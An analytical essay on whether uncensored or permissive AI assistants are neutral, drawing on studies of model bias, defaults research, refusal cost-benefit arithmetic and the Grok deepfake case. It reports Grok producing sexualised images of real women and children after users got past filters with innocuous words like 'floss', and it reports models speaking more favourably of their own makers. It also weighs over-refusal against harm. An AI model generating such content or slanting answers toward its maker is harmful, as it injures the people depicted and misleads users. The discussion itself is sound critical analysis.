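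Christian and colleagues found the same split in Gemma and Llama themselves, including versions with no post-training. So it is, if anything, generous to assume that both answers earn an equal reward. If the model that assigns the rewards has a leaning, training can reinforce what was already there.

Enough training in the other direction does help. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma was widest at the start and then narrowed, though in one run it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two close together, and even then a gap remained between each of them and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

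Christian and colleagues did not test uncensored models, and a one-word answer to "what is the greatest thing ever?" is very different from advice about a job abroad. But their results make it hard to treat a base model as blank, which weakens Hartford's technical argument for uncensored models. A developer who starts from an uncensored model to avoid building on OpenAI's choices is still building on the leanings of Llama or Gemma.

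### Two uncensored models on Taiwan

Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested the claim more directly by comparing two models with uncensored copies of themselves. One was Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, and the other was a version of Qwen, whose Chinese developer has to follow China's content rules. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and says openly that the study's "ROC side" is his own position. (ROC stands for the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and PRC for the People's Republic of China, which claims Taiwan.)

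The test used 22 pairs of opposing statements. Sixteen were about Taiwan's status, three were about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and three were controls about other countries. Each model had to answer yes or no to every statement in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. A program converted the Traditional version to Simplified character by character, so the two had the same wording.

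For each pair, Ko subtracted the probability of a yes to the PRC statement from the probability of a yes to the ROC statement. If a model answers yes to the ROC statement 80% of the time and to the PRC statement 30%, the pair scores +0.5. Index S is the average over the pairs. A model at +1 always affirms the ROC side and rejects the PRC side, a model at −1 does the reverse, and a model at 0 favors neither side on average. Because of the subtraction, a model can't raise its score just by answering yes more often to everything.

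These are the scores on the sixteen pairs about Taiwan's status:

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, uncensored | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, uncensored | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, uncensored, with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

Removing the refusals barely changed Bolt's scores, but it made Bolt more likely to say yes. The share of yes answers rose from 22% to 51% when Bolt was asked in Traditional characters whether Taiwan is a country, and from 42% to 60% when it was asked whether Taiwan is part of the PRC. Anyone who had tried only the second question would have concluded that uncensoring had revealed hidden pro-Beijing views. Ko's pilot study suggested the same thing before the full test contradicted it. However, Bolt is a weak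 test of what removing refusals does, because the original model had refused only one of 243 open questions on these subjects.

Qwen is a better test, and its uncensored copy did answer differently. The original refused 23 of 27 open questions about 1989, and none of its 27 replies said that the army had fired on civilians. The uncensored copy refused none of them, and its scores on the 1989 pairs were between +0.42 and +0.67, up from about zero for the original. People who install uncensored models to get around political censorship therefore do get answers they could not get before, and some of those answers differ in substance.

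But the uncensored Qwen still agreed with the statement "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" 77% of the time in Traditional characters, 98% in Simplified and 80% in English. It also kept using Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 without attributing them. How readily it discussed the subject had changed much more than what it said about Taiwan's status.

Ko's scores partly measure distance from his own opinion, and he concedes that "a reference answer is a position". He also found that changing "Taiwan" to "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" in the statements, and naming the PRC in full, raised every model's average score by 0.10 to 0.33. For Bolt, this rewording changed the score more than removing the refusals did. So +1 can't be treated as the neutral answer, and neither can zero, because a model could score zero by agreeing with both sides.

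The original Bolt answered yes to "Taiwan is part of the PRC" 91% of the time in Simplified characters and 6% of the time in Traditional ones. The correct answer can't depend on the script, so this comparison holds regardless of who is right about Taiwan. Control statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed almost no gap, so the model was not just worse at reading Simplified Chinese. Ko suspects that the training text caused the gap. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, those that mentioned Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. The sample isn't either model's training data, but it suggests how a model could pick up a political position without anyone at NVIDIA intending it.

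A model's values include its ordinary moral judgement as well as its politics. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that removing the refusals from one open model, OLMo-3, left its moral judgements almost unchanged. The paper also found that moral understanding forms while a model is learning to predict text, and that the habit of refusing comes later. Refusal and moral judgement were less separate in Llama, so this may not be true of every model.

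### Four sentences that overrode the default

The last row of the table is the best evidence for the makers of permissive assistants. Ko used a four-sentence system prompt to tell the uncensored Qwen that it was the assistant of a user in Taiwan, that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, and that it could explain Beijing's claims but not state them as fact. The prompt also specified which language to answer in. The model's scores jumped almost to the top of the scale, and the gap between scripts nearly vanished. Its scores on 1989 also rose, although the prompt did not mention 1989.

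Nous Research describes its models as "aligned to your values", and this is roughly what that would look like. A paragraph that any user could write in a minute overrode a leaning that had survived the removal of every refusal. A defender could reasonably say that values this easy to replace are more like a phone's factory settings than convictions, and that an assistant should come with some default as long as its owner can change it.

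Ko also cautions that the prompt states the facts the test asks about, so a high score shows that the model follows what it has just read, not that it has learned anything. He adds that a prompt with the opposite message would presumably work just as well, though he did not try one. This second point is hardly a criticism for someone who values steerability, because a steerable assistant should take on any user's outlook.

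Ko also gave the prompt only to the uncensored Qwen, so we can't tell from his results whether the original would have followed it less well. His experiment therefore supports making models steerable more than it supports removing their refusals. A model can be steerable without having its refusals removed, since an assistant could follow a user's instructions about Taiwan closely and still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent.

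Users also have to know that the model has a leaning to override. Simplified characters are standard in Singapore too, and a student there who uses them to ask Bolt whether Taiwan is part of the PRC will probably get a plain yes. Nothing in the answer will show her that the same question in Traditional characters would probably have got a no, so she has no reason to write a four-sentence system prompt to correct it. The system prompt works well for people who already know what they want the model to say about Taiwan, but it does much less for people who are asking because they don't know.

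### Removing refusals can add something

Uncensoring a model can also change behaviour unrelated to refusing. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* ("abliteration" is a common name for one way of removing refusals), Fafuła (2026) looked for such side effects in decisions about shares. He tested a version of Gemma, a version of Qwen and an uncensored copy of each. All four models received the same reports on 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange for each of 18 weeks. For each company and week, each model bet five times on whether the share would go up or down, which made 21,600 decisions in all.

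The uncensored Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the uncensored Qwen 7.4 points more often. The originals had never refused the task, so there were no refusals to remove. The market was mostly rising in those months, but both versions of each model read the same reports, and the uncensored versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. The uncensored versions were no better than the originals at predicting prices.

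Fafuła's result does not show that uncensored models have different values from the originals, because optimism isn't a moral view. Two people can agree completely about honesty, fairness and what makes a life go well, and still disagree about whether a share will rise on Friday. The result does count against the idea that an uncensored model is the original minus its refusals. It could also matter to users, because a man who asks whether to put his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant may get a more optimistic answer from the uncensored model without having asked for one.

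It is uncertain how far the result extends, because one person made both uncensored copies and the models did only one kind of task, in Polish. Fafuła also found that expressed confidence rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma, and takes this as evidence that uncensoring doesn't simply let a model express views it already had. But the fall in Gemma was less than one point on a hundred-point scale, so it is weak evidence. He allows that the extra optimism may be part of a general shift towards being positive and agreeable. That would fit with Bolt agreeing with both sides about Taiwan, and with Samuel Hunter's remark that some uncensored models have a jarringly bubbly persona. If there is such a shift, removing refusals also makes an assistant somewhat too agreeable.

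### Leanings that were never refusals

Much of what people dislike in ordinary assistants is in their answers, not their refusals. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish "hard censorship", in which a model declines to answer, from "soft censorship", in which it answers but leaves out something important, such as the accusations of genocide against Stalin. They studied 156,486 replies from 14 models to requests for information about political figures, and only 3.3% were refusals. Even if uncensoring those models had turned every refusal into a full and fair answer, it would not have targeted the other 96.7% of replies.

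Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, document a slant of this kind. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, then scored how favourable each reply was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies', while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of this. On a scale from 0 (no loyalty) to 1 (complete loyalty), xAI's models scored highest, at 0.15. DeepSeek has asserted the value-neutrality thesis, stating that "The technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application", yet its own models favoured the company. Finke and Casper tested ordinary models, so we don't yet know whether an uncensored copy would show the same loyalty, but the models they tested showed it in replies that contained no refusal to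 remove.

A leaning can be as small as the choice of a single word. In *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, llmmadness summarises an April 2026 study by the website Morgin.ai, which compared seven pretrained models from five labs. For example, "The family faces immediate" could be followed by "eviction", "hardship" or "deportation". Morgin.ai found that models trained on text filtered for safety gave charged words much less probability than models trained on open data did, even when the filtered models didn't refuse to use those words. It calls this shortfall a "flinch" and reports that it persists in supposedly uncensored models. We would expect this from the reweighting formula, because training that doesn't favour a word leaves it as improbable as before.

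Morgin.ai defines a word's shortfall as the gap between the probability a model gives it and the probability it should get based on fluency alone. But fluency doesn't determine how likely "deportation" should be compared with "eviction" in a sentence about what a family faces. In practice, the standard is models trained on open data, and an open collection of web pages also favors some words over others. The study shows that filtered and unfiltered models differ in their choice of charged words, but it doesn't show that the unfiltered models' choices are right.

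### Who decides what counts as biased?

Anyone who tries to remove biased answers as well as refusals, as Hartford set out to do, faces the same difficulty. Readers of any politics can recognise most refusals, such as "I can't help with that". But an answer is biased compared with some better answer, so whoever does the filtering needs an idea of what the better answer would have been.

Suppose the training examples include a question about raising the minimum wage. One reply says it would raise the pay of the poorest workers and doesn't mention jobs. Another says it would eliminate jobs and mentions pay only briefly. An economist who expects large job losses will think the first reply misses the main point, and one who expects hardly any will think the same of the second. Someone has to decide which replies, if any, to delete, and that choice affects what the model learns about the minimum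 wage.

Searching for keywords still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the words, and the search also makes mistakes. Ko ran his models' answers through two published keyword lists, one of them his own, that are supposed to detect Beijing's position on Taiwan. The lists flagged 89 of the original Bolt's answers, but 64 of those did not assert that position. Many only reported that the Chinese government claims Taiwan. Some denied the claim and were flagged anyway, because a sentence saying that Taiwan is not part of the PRC still contains the words "part of the PRC". A developer who used such lists to clean training data would remove some of the fairest answers.

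According to Ko, NVIDIA did something like this with the model Bolt came from, using keyword filters to remove training examples that promoted "nationalistic narratives". Somebody at NVIDIA presumably had to decide which narratives count as nationalistic, and whether an ordinary American account of the Second World War does. Bolt still gave different answers in the two scripts, though Ko notes that NVIDIA doesn't say whether the filters covered Chinese.

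A filter could rely on agreement instead of one person's opinion. Noels and colleagues had no independent record of what a model ought to mention about each politician, so they counted an omission only when enough of the other replies included the point. This is a sensible way to measure how models differ, but it would be circular as a filter for bias, because a slant that most models share would become the standard and a model that departed from it would look biased. Stray's test of equal approval from each side would avoid that problem.

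Cleaning training data too thoroughly may also have a drawback. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. They suggest that a model trained on more toxic text can be easier to steer away from toxicity later, apparently because it represents toxicity more distinctly. It isn't known whether the same holds for political slant, but if it does, a model trained without any propaganda may be harder to keep from repeating it.

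Deleting all the arguable examples would not produce a balanced model either. If a developer removed every reply about the minimum wage, the model would answer questions on the subject from what it had learned in pretraining. If it favoured a higher minimum wage 70% of the time before fine-tuning, it would probably continue to do so.

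## Is doing whatever is asked itself a value choice?

A model has to answer questions about the minimum wage somehow, and it also has to settle whatever else a user leaves unspecified, such as how long a reply should be or whether to mention a risk. What it does in those cases is its default. Even an assistant that "just does what was asked" needs defaults, because requests don't settle everything. People who call a permissive assistant neutral tend to overlook this. The defaults matter because people don't routinely change the ones they dislike.

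### How much defaults matter

The most famous evidence is a figure on organ donation that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. It is often used in teaching about defaults (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019, *When and why defaults influence decisions*). In four European countries where people had to sign up as donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. In countries that treated everyone as a donor unless they objected, the share was between 86% and almost 100%.

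Countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment. They asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Among those told that they were not donors but could change this, 42% ended up as donors. The share was 82% among those told that they were donors but could change this, and 79% among those who had to choose without a default. Changing the default took one click, so effort can't explain much of the gap.

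But registration does not always lead to a transplant, because families object and some hospitals are better equipped than others. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that actual donations were only about 16% higher where donation was the default. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed the later evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives?* and also found more donations and transplants under presumed consent, but they treat the default as one factor among many.

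Retirement saving offers a cleaner comparison. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees joined its savings plan only if they signed up. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically, put 3% of their pay into a cautious money market fund, and let them leave or change the terms at any time. Among employees with 3 to 15 months in the job, 37% of those hired just before the change were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired after it. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but this seems to have made almost no difference.

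People can stick with a default because they like it. Madrian and Shea could test this explanation because employees hired earlier had the same options without the default. Only 1% of those earlier employees were saving 3% in the money market fund, compared with 61% of the new employees. The default also led some people to save less. By Madrian and Shea's estimate, about 12% of the new employees were saving 3% when they would otherwise have picked another rate, and most earlier savers had picked 6% or more. Some employees apparently took the 3% as the company's advice.

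Automatic enrolment has a smaller effect on how much people eventually save. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine such plans and found that it raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, partly because people change jobs and withdraw the money.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-out default with an opt-in one. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. Where the choice was a simple yes or no, the opt-out version increased the share of people who ended up with the option by about 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. The default worked as expected in 46 cases, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two. Defaults worked better where people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. How easy they were to change made no detectable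 difference, although few of the studies varied the ease by much. The researchers also had to rely on two coders' judgement of what each design would have made people think.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish nudges that worked, which inflates such averages. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues were similarly sceptical in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022).

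Defaults may still have an effect after these corrections. Maier and colleagues sorted nudges into three groups and found the evidence inconclusive for only one, the group that changes how options are arranged, which includes defaults. The corrected average effect for that group was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43. Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for publication bias in studies of defaults and found, if anything, that some large effects were missing, but they warn that their tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

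Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also questions what an average near zero means. The correction models assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If it is centered near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published effects were in the expected direction. Perhaps researchers hid many failures, or perhaps most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The data don't show which explanation is right, but some nudges work under either one.

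Defaults also affect some people less than others. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which the advantage of a default was trivial or absent when people took longer to decide. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, nudges work better when people already wanted the option. This gives some support to defenders of permissive design, since whoever sets the default does not control a person with firm views and time to think.

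An assistant's default, though, does more than influence a choice. The employees Madrian and Shea studied knew that they had a savings plan and could change it. Someone who asks a chatbot about her headache gets a reply that either mentions when to call a doctor or doesn't, and she is never asked which she wants. The default would determine what she reads even if nudges had no effect on anyone's decisions.

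### Is some default unavoidable?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the best-known argument that nobody can avoid setting defaults. Their usual example is a cafeteria. The food has to go in some order, and the order affects what people eat, so the manager influences their lunch whatever she does. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), they argue that people often have no settled preferences, so a default cannot simply follow them. They conclude that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided", and that institutions should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

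The premise seems right, but the conclusion goes too far. Suppose one manager puts the fruit first because she wants her customers to be healthier, while another leaves the food wherever the delivery driver put it. Both affect what people eat, but only the first is trying to, and paternalism requires acting for the person's own good. People also tend to accept whatever description of a situation they are given, and an essay in Cato Unbound, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, accuses advocates of nudging of exploiting this by presenting paternalism as inevitable.

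So the maker of a permissive assistant can admit to influencing users and still deny steering them. The difference is real, and many people would rather deal with the second manager than the first. But suppose the second manager learns that the driver always leaves the cakes by the till and that diabetic customers keep buying them. If she still moves nothing, she has decided that interfering would be worse than leaving the cakes there. She may be right, but that is a judgement about what matters. The leanings a model picks up from its training text are much like the driver's arrangement, so makers of assistants are in the second manager's position once they know what their models tend to do.

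The other reply to Sunstein and Thaler is that an institution can make people choose. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* reports that Thaler and Sunstein themselves favoured this for organ donation and expected it to register as many donors as presumed consent would. Johnson and Goldstein's experiment fits that expectation, since 79% agreed to donate when they had to choose and 82% when donation was the default. But some people decline to choose even when asked directly. When Virginia required an answer about organ donation, about 24% of the first million people said they were undecided, and the state still needed a rule for them.

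An assistant could ask users at sign-up whether they want to hear about risks they didn't ask about, or to be told when they seem to be mistaken. This would be better than guessing, and it would suit a maker who believes in user choice. The maker would still have influence, because "Do you want safety information?" and "Do you want to be lectured?" could describe the same setting and would get different answers. This approach also works only for a handful of questions, and a single reply involves far more decisions than anyone would be willing to make in advance.

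### What a request leaves open

Suppose a woman asks an assistant what ratio of bleach to vinegar to use to clean her shower. Mixing the two releases chlorine gas, which can injure her lungs. She hasn't said what kind of reply she wants, so the assistant has to decide how to answer.

| Left open by the request | If the reply includes it | If the reply leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | She may feel comfortable asking more, or find the chattiness irritating | The reply is quicker to read and may seem cold |
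| Detail | She learns how cleaning products work, if she reads that far | She gets a number and no way of judging it |
| Caveats | She knows which parts of the answer are uncertain | The answer sounds more certain than it is |
| Correction of a false premise | She learns that people should not mix the two | The reply confirms her belief that they should |
| Mention of a risk | She reads about the chlorine gas | She finds out in the shower |

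Every entry in the right-hand column is still a setting. Any reply has a length and a tone, even if the tone is flat. Leaving out a caveat changes how confident the answer sounds. Giving a ratio without comment endorses the idea that there is a right ratio, and it is also sycophantic if the assistant has learned to do this because users like agreement.

Giving her only the ratio she asked for is a choice about how to interpret people, and a rather unusual one. A defender might say that respecting her means answering the question as she put it, but in the ordinary reading she is asking how to get her shower clean. A friend who knew some chemistry would not consider the gas a separate topic. We don't usually think that a pharmacist who answers only the literal question has been especially neutral.

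Most makers of permissive models would probably want a reply about mixing bleach with another cleaner to mention that the mixture releases chlorine gas, even if the user didn't ask. They could say that this is information, which they favour, whereas a warning tells people what to do. The distinction is sensible in some cases, and much of the annoyance with ordinary assistants is about sentences like "Please consult a professional before cleaning" rather than "This mixture releases chlorine gas." But a reply that mentioned everything true about bleach would be useless, so someone has to decide which unrequested facts to include, and that requires some view of what matters to the person asking.

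### Can users set the values themselves?

Defenders of permissive design can reply that the maker's default is only a placeholder because a user can override it, as Ko did with his system prompt about Taiwan. A user can ask once for blunt answers with no mention of risk, or for the opposite.

*I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) surveyed 169 people who had customised an AI. Of these, 89% used it for practical help, such as coding, writing or ideas, and 26% also used it more socially, for instance when they were bored or wanted mental health advice. So customising is not confined to hobbyists with elaborate companions. But because everyone in the study had already customised an AI, the survey doesn't measure how common customising is.

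The best figure comes from a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults, reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026). Of those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 74.8% said they did not change its tone settings. The participants came from an online survey platform and were probably more at ease with technology than most people, so the share in the whole population may be higher. Tone is also among the easiest things to change. According to 9to5Mac, ChatGPT offered seven personalities and a custom instructions box in early 2026.

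Figures on which model people use are consistent with this, though harder to interpret. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a slower, more careful "reasoning" model generally had to pick it from a menu. OpenAI then introduced a router, which *Introducing GPT-5* describes as choosing a model to suit each request. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Some of the rise among free users may reflect better access. But Plus subscribers were already paying for a plan that let them choose a reasoning model, and 93% of them did not use one on a typical day before the router.

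OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reports that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when the company decided to withdraw it. This is weaker evidence of inertia than it looks, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available only to paying customers, so most users could not choose it, and many paying customers presumably preferred the newer model.

None of these figures shows why people leave the settings alone. The 74.8% may include many who tried the standard tone and liked it. To find out, a company would have to give new users a different default, as the employer in Madrian and Shea's study did by accident. If most of them kept that one too, users had not chosen the old default in any strong sense. An AI company could easily run this experiment, and some may have done so privately.

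The survey does show that a maker can't leave the question to users, because most of them will keep the default. Suppose a million people use an assistant every week, and three-quarters never change the tone settings. Those 750,000 people are probably no more likely to write instructions about risks and false premises, which few of them would think of, so the maker's default on chlorine gas is the only one they will get. The default matters more when users trust the assistant. In the same survey, 66.9% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health, and Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults have more effect when people take them as recommendations.

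### One policy for many askers

Thousands of people send an assistant nearly the same message as the woman with the shower, and its maker can't tell them apart. The maker sets one policy for all of them instead of deciding how to answer her in particular. Because the policy covers so many people, it is possible to estimate roughly how much harm it does.

Take the question of how to fast for five days. Most people who ask it are healthy or merely curious. A few have an eating disorder or take insulin, and would come to harm. (People other than the user can also come to harm, but this example leaves them out.) Let p be the share of askers whom an answer would harm, and let H be how bad that harm is. The rest would lose something worth B if the assistant refused. The average cost per asker is then:

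cost of complying = p × H

cost of refusing = (1 − p) × B

Complying does less damage overall than refusing when H ÷ B is below (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the share of askers who would come to harm, H is how bad that harm is, and B is how bad it is to go without an answer. If one asker in 1,000 would come to harm, the threshold is 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999, so complying does less damage unless the harm is more than 999 times as bad as going without an answer. If one asker in 20 would come to harm, the threshold drops to 19.

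The right policy for the same request can therefore depend on which product receives it. One in 1,000 might be about right for a general chatbot, and one in 20 might be too low for an app that helps people recover from eating disorders. Companies have a similar reason for treating teenagers differently.

An assistant that always complies makes the same decision for every value of p and H. In the recovery app, complying implies that harming a user is less than 19 times as bad as leaving a question unanswered, even if the harm is two weeks in intensive care. An assistant that always refuses makes the opposite mistake. If a recipe would give one reader in 1,000 an upset stomach, refusing to share it implies that an upset stomach is more than 999 times as bad as not getting the recipe. The makers of these assistants may never have thought about such ratios, but their policies make sense only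 if the ratios are right.

The case for permissive design is also strong here. Most requests are like the recipe, with a small p and a modest H, so complying is usually correct by a wide margin. Companies also have reasons to err toward caution. One harmed user can lead to a lawsuit and bad press, while 999 people who went without an answer just leave and forget about it. A maker who distrusts companies' estimates might sensibly prefer a simple rule that is nearly always right to a calculation that is usually biased. But this argument is based on consequences, and it supports "almost always comply" better than "always comply".

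The sum is also correct only if refusing prevents all the harm. If half of the people at risk would find the instructions elsewhere, refusing prevents only half the harm, and the thresholds double to 1,998 and 38. Users who aren't at risk can look elsewhere too, so they may lose less than B, which would lower the thresholds. When the information is on the first page of any search engine, answering may add almost no harm and refusing may take almost nothing from users, so the decision hardly matters.

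Complying and refusing aren't the only options. An assistant could explain how people fast and add one sentence saying that it is dangerous for anyone who takes insulin or has had an eating disorder. Suppose the sentence prevents 60% of the harm, and reading it costs everyone else 0.02, where going without an answer costs 1. These are invented figures for 100,000 askers, 100 of whom are at risk:

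| How bad the harm is | Total cost of complying | Cost of complying with the added sentence | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,398 | 99,900 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 21,998 | 99,900 |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 81,998 | 99,900 |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 201,998 | 99,900 |

When the harm is 10 times as bad as a missed answer, the plain reply is best, and the added sentence is the kind of pointless disclaimer that users complain about. When the harm is 500 or 2,000 times as bad, the added sentence is best. At 2,000, a maker who could only choose between complying and refusing would refuse, and 99,900 people would lose an answer that they could have had with one extra sentence to read. Refusing is best only when the harm is 5,000 times as bad.

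Much depends on whether the sentence changes what people do. After correcting for publication bias, Maier and colleagues found evidence that nudges that provide information have no effect on average. If that held here, the 60% would be far too high. But many such nudges present facts people roughly know already, such as the calories in a cake. Telling someone that mixing two cleaning products makes a poisonous gas is more likely to change what she does. Someone with an eating disorder may already know the dangers of fasting, so the sentence may not affect her.

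### Should the costs be added up at all?

Some defenders of permissive assistants would reject this calculation. They would say that a healthy adult who asks about fasting has a right to an answer, even if a stranger with the same question might misuse it. Adding up the harms and benefits to everyone who asks treats them as one person, whose losses can be made up for by gains. John Rawls made much the same criticism of utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most total well-being.

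This is a serious objection, and most people accept something like it in other areas. We allow mountaineering even though some climbers will die each year. But refusing to add up harms across people doesn't necessarily favour compliance. One alternative is to compare people's complaints one at a time. If the assistant always refuses, the healthy asker can complain that he had to look up fasting somewhere else. If it always complies, the asker who ends up in hospital has a much larger complaint, which is no smaller because 999 other people found the answer handy. If only the largest individual complaint counts, the assistant should refuse, even when adding up the harms would favour complying.

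The defender must therefore also claim that the woman in hospital has no complaint, because she asked the question and decided what to do with the answer. That claim assumes that it is good for people to run their own lives and that whoever makes a choice is responsible for what follows. This position is respectable and has a long history in liberal thought, but it also depends on her having understood the risk and been in a state to weigh it, which the maker of the assistant can't check.

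A right to an answer is also more than a right to be left alone. If the police confiscated the man's book on fasting, they would be interfering with him, but a librarian who declined to recommend one would only be failing to help. Saying that the assistant owes him help gives his freedom to get information more weight than the maker's freedom to withhold it. Someone who runs a model on his own computer can say that nobody else's freedom is involved because the model is his, but he is then relying on the value of ownership.

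## Is it neutral between the user and other people?

The fasting example covered only the people asking, but many requests affect someone outside the conversation. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph and asks for a version in which she is naked. She would be horrified, and the assistant can't satisfy both of them. An assistant that always does what its user asks will put his wishes ahead of hers.

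A permissive assistant puts the user's wishes above the interests of everyone else. Often that is fine. If it helps someone write a strong job application, the other applicants lose out but have nothing to complain about. In the case of the photograph, putting the user first needs a defence. A defender could say that the assistant treats the man who uploaded it and the woman in it equally, because she could upload a photograph of him. But that is equality between users, which doesn't help her if she has never opened the app.

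### Who should enforce the harm principle?

The usual liberal test for such conflicts is the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may use force or social pressure against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people, and never just for the adult's own good. Mill did not think every loss justifies interference. He thought, for example, that someone who loses a job to a better candidate has no claim to protection. He also thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

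Most defenders of permissive design accept something like this. Hartford holds users responsible for what they do with a model, as with a knife, which would make little sense unless some uses were wrong. Teknium and colleagues count refusal as the right answer to requests about human trafficking. So hardly anyone argues that the man has a right to the picture. The dispute is over whether the tool, his conscience or the law should stop him.

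Mill's principle doesn't settle that, because it concerns when society may use its power over someone, and an assistant that declines to make a picture isn't forcing anyone. But Mill did discuss a similar problem, the sale of poisons. He thought the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Since poison also has good uses, he preferred to let people buy it and have the shop record the buyer's name and address, the amount, and the stated purpose. Innocent buyers could then still get poison, and the police could use the record to look for suspects if somebody died.

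### What happened with Grok

The best-documented case of the photograph problem is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok's maker, xAI, did not intend it to be fully permissive. The company's policy prohibited pornographic likenesses of real people, and Grok had filters, but they were not good enough.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gives the fullest account in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026; PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses). On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Within days, users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, sometimes using innocent-looking words such as "floss" to get past the safeguards. When users asked in a public thread, Grok's account posted the result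 there.

On 28 December, the account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, and the companies began investigating. On 8 January 2026, xAI blocked the account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the rest of Grok on 14 January.

Estimates of the scale vary. The New York Times (2026) estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, about 41% of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classified 20,000 images with the help of AI, found 12,995 sexualised,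 and scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok made. By the same arithmetic, the figure for children comes from only about 100 images in the sample.

According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, the Center's definition of a sexualised image includes images of people in underwear or swimwear. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone consented, so 3 million is not a count of victims. The Canadian regulator took no position on the exact number.

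Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, found that 53% of Grok's images in the last week of December showed people in minimal attire, and Computer Weekly reports that 81% of those were of women. By 13 and 14 January, the share in minimal attire had fallen to about 10%. Users' values probably didn't change much in two weeks, so it seems likely that xAI's changes to Grok caused much of the drop. Bad publicity and the threat of prosecution also grew in those weeks, and the paywall changed who was using the tool, so these may have contributed too.

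### Is the user responsible?

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's first public response, which was that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The companies told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that the companies themselves did not have to get consent from the people depicted. This is close to Hartford's argument about the knife, but the companies run Grok as a service.

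The regulator rejected this argument. Users supplied the prompts and photographs, but the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as a business. In June 2026, the regulator found that both companies had broken the law by using people's photographs to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. It also found that they could have foreseen more than they did. In its own privacy assessment, xAI had considered the possibility that someone would use Grok for sexual exploitation, but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk.

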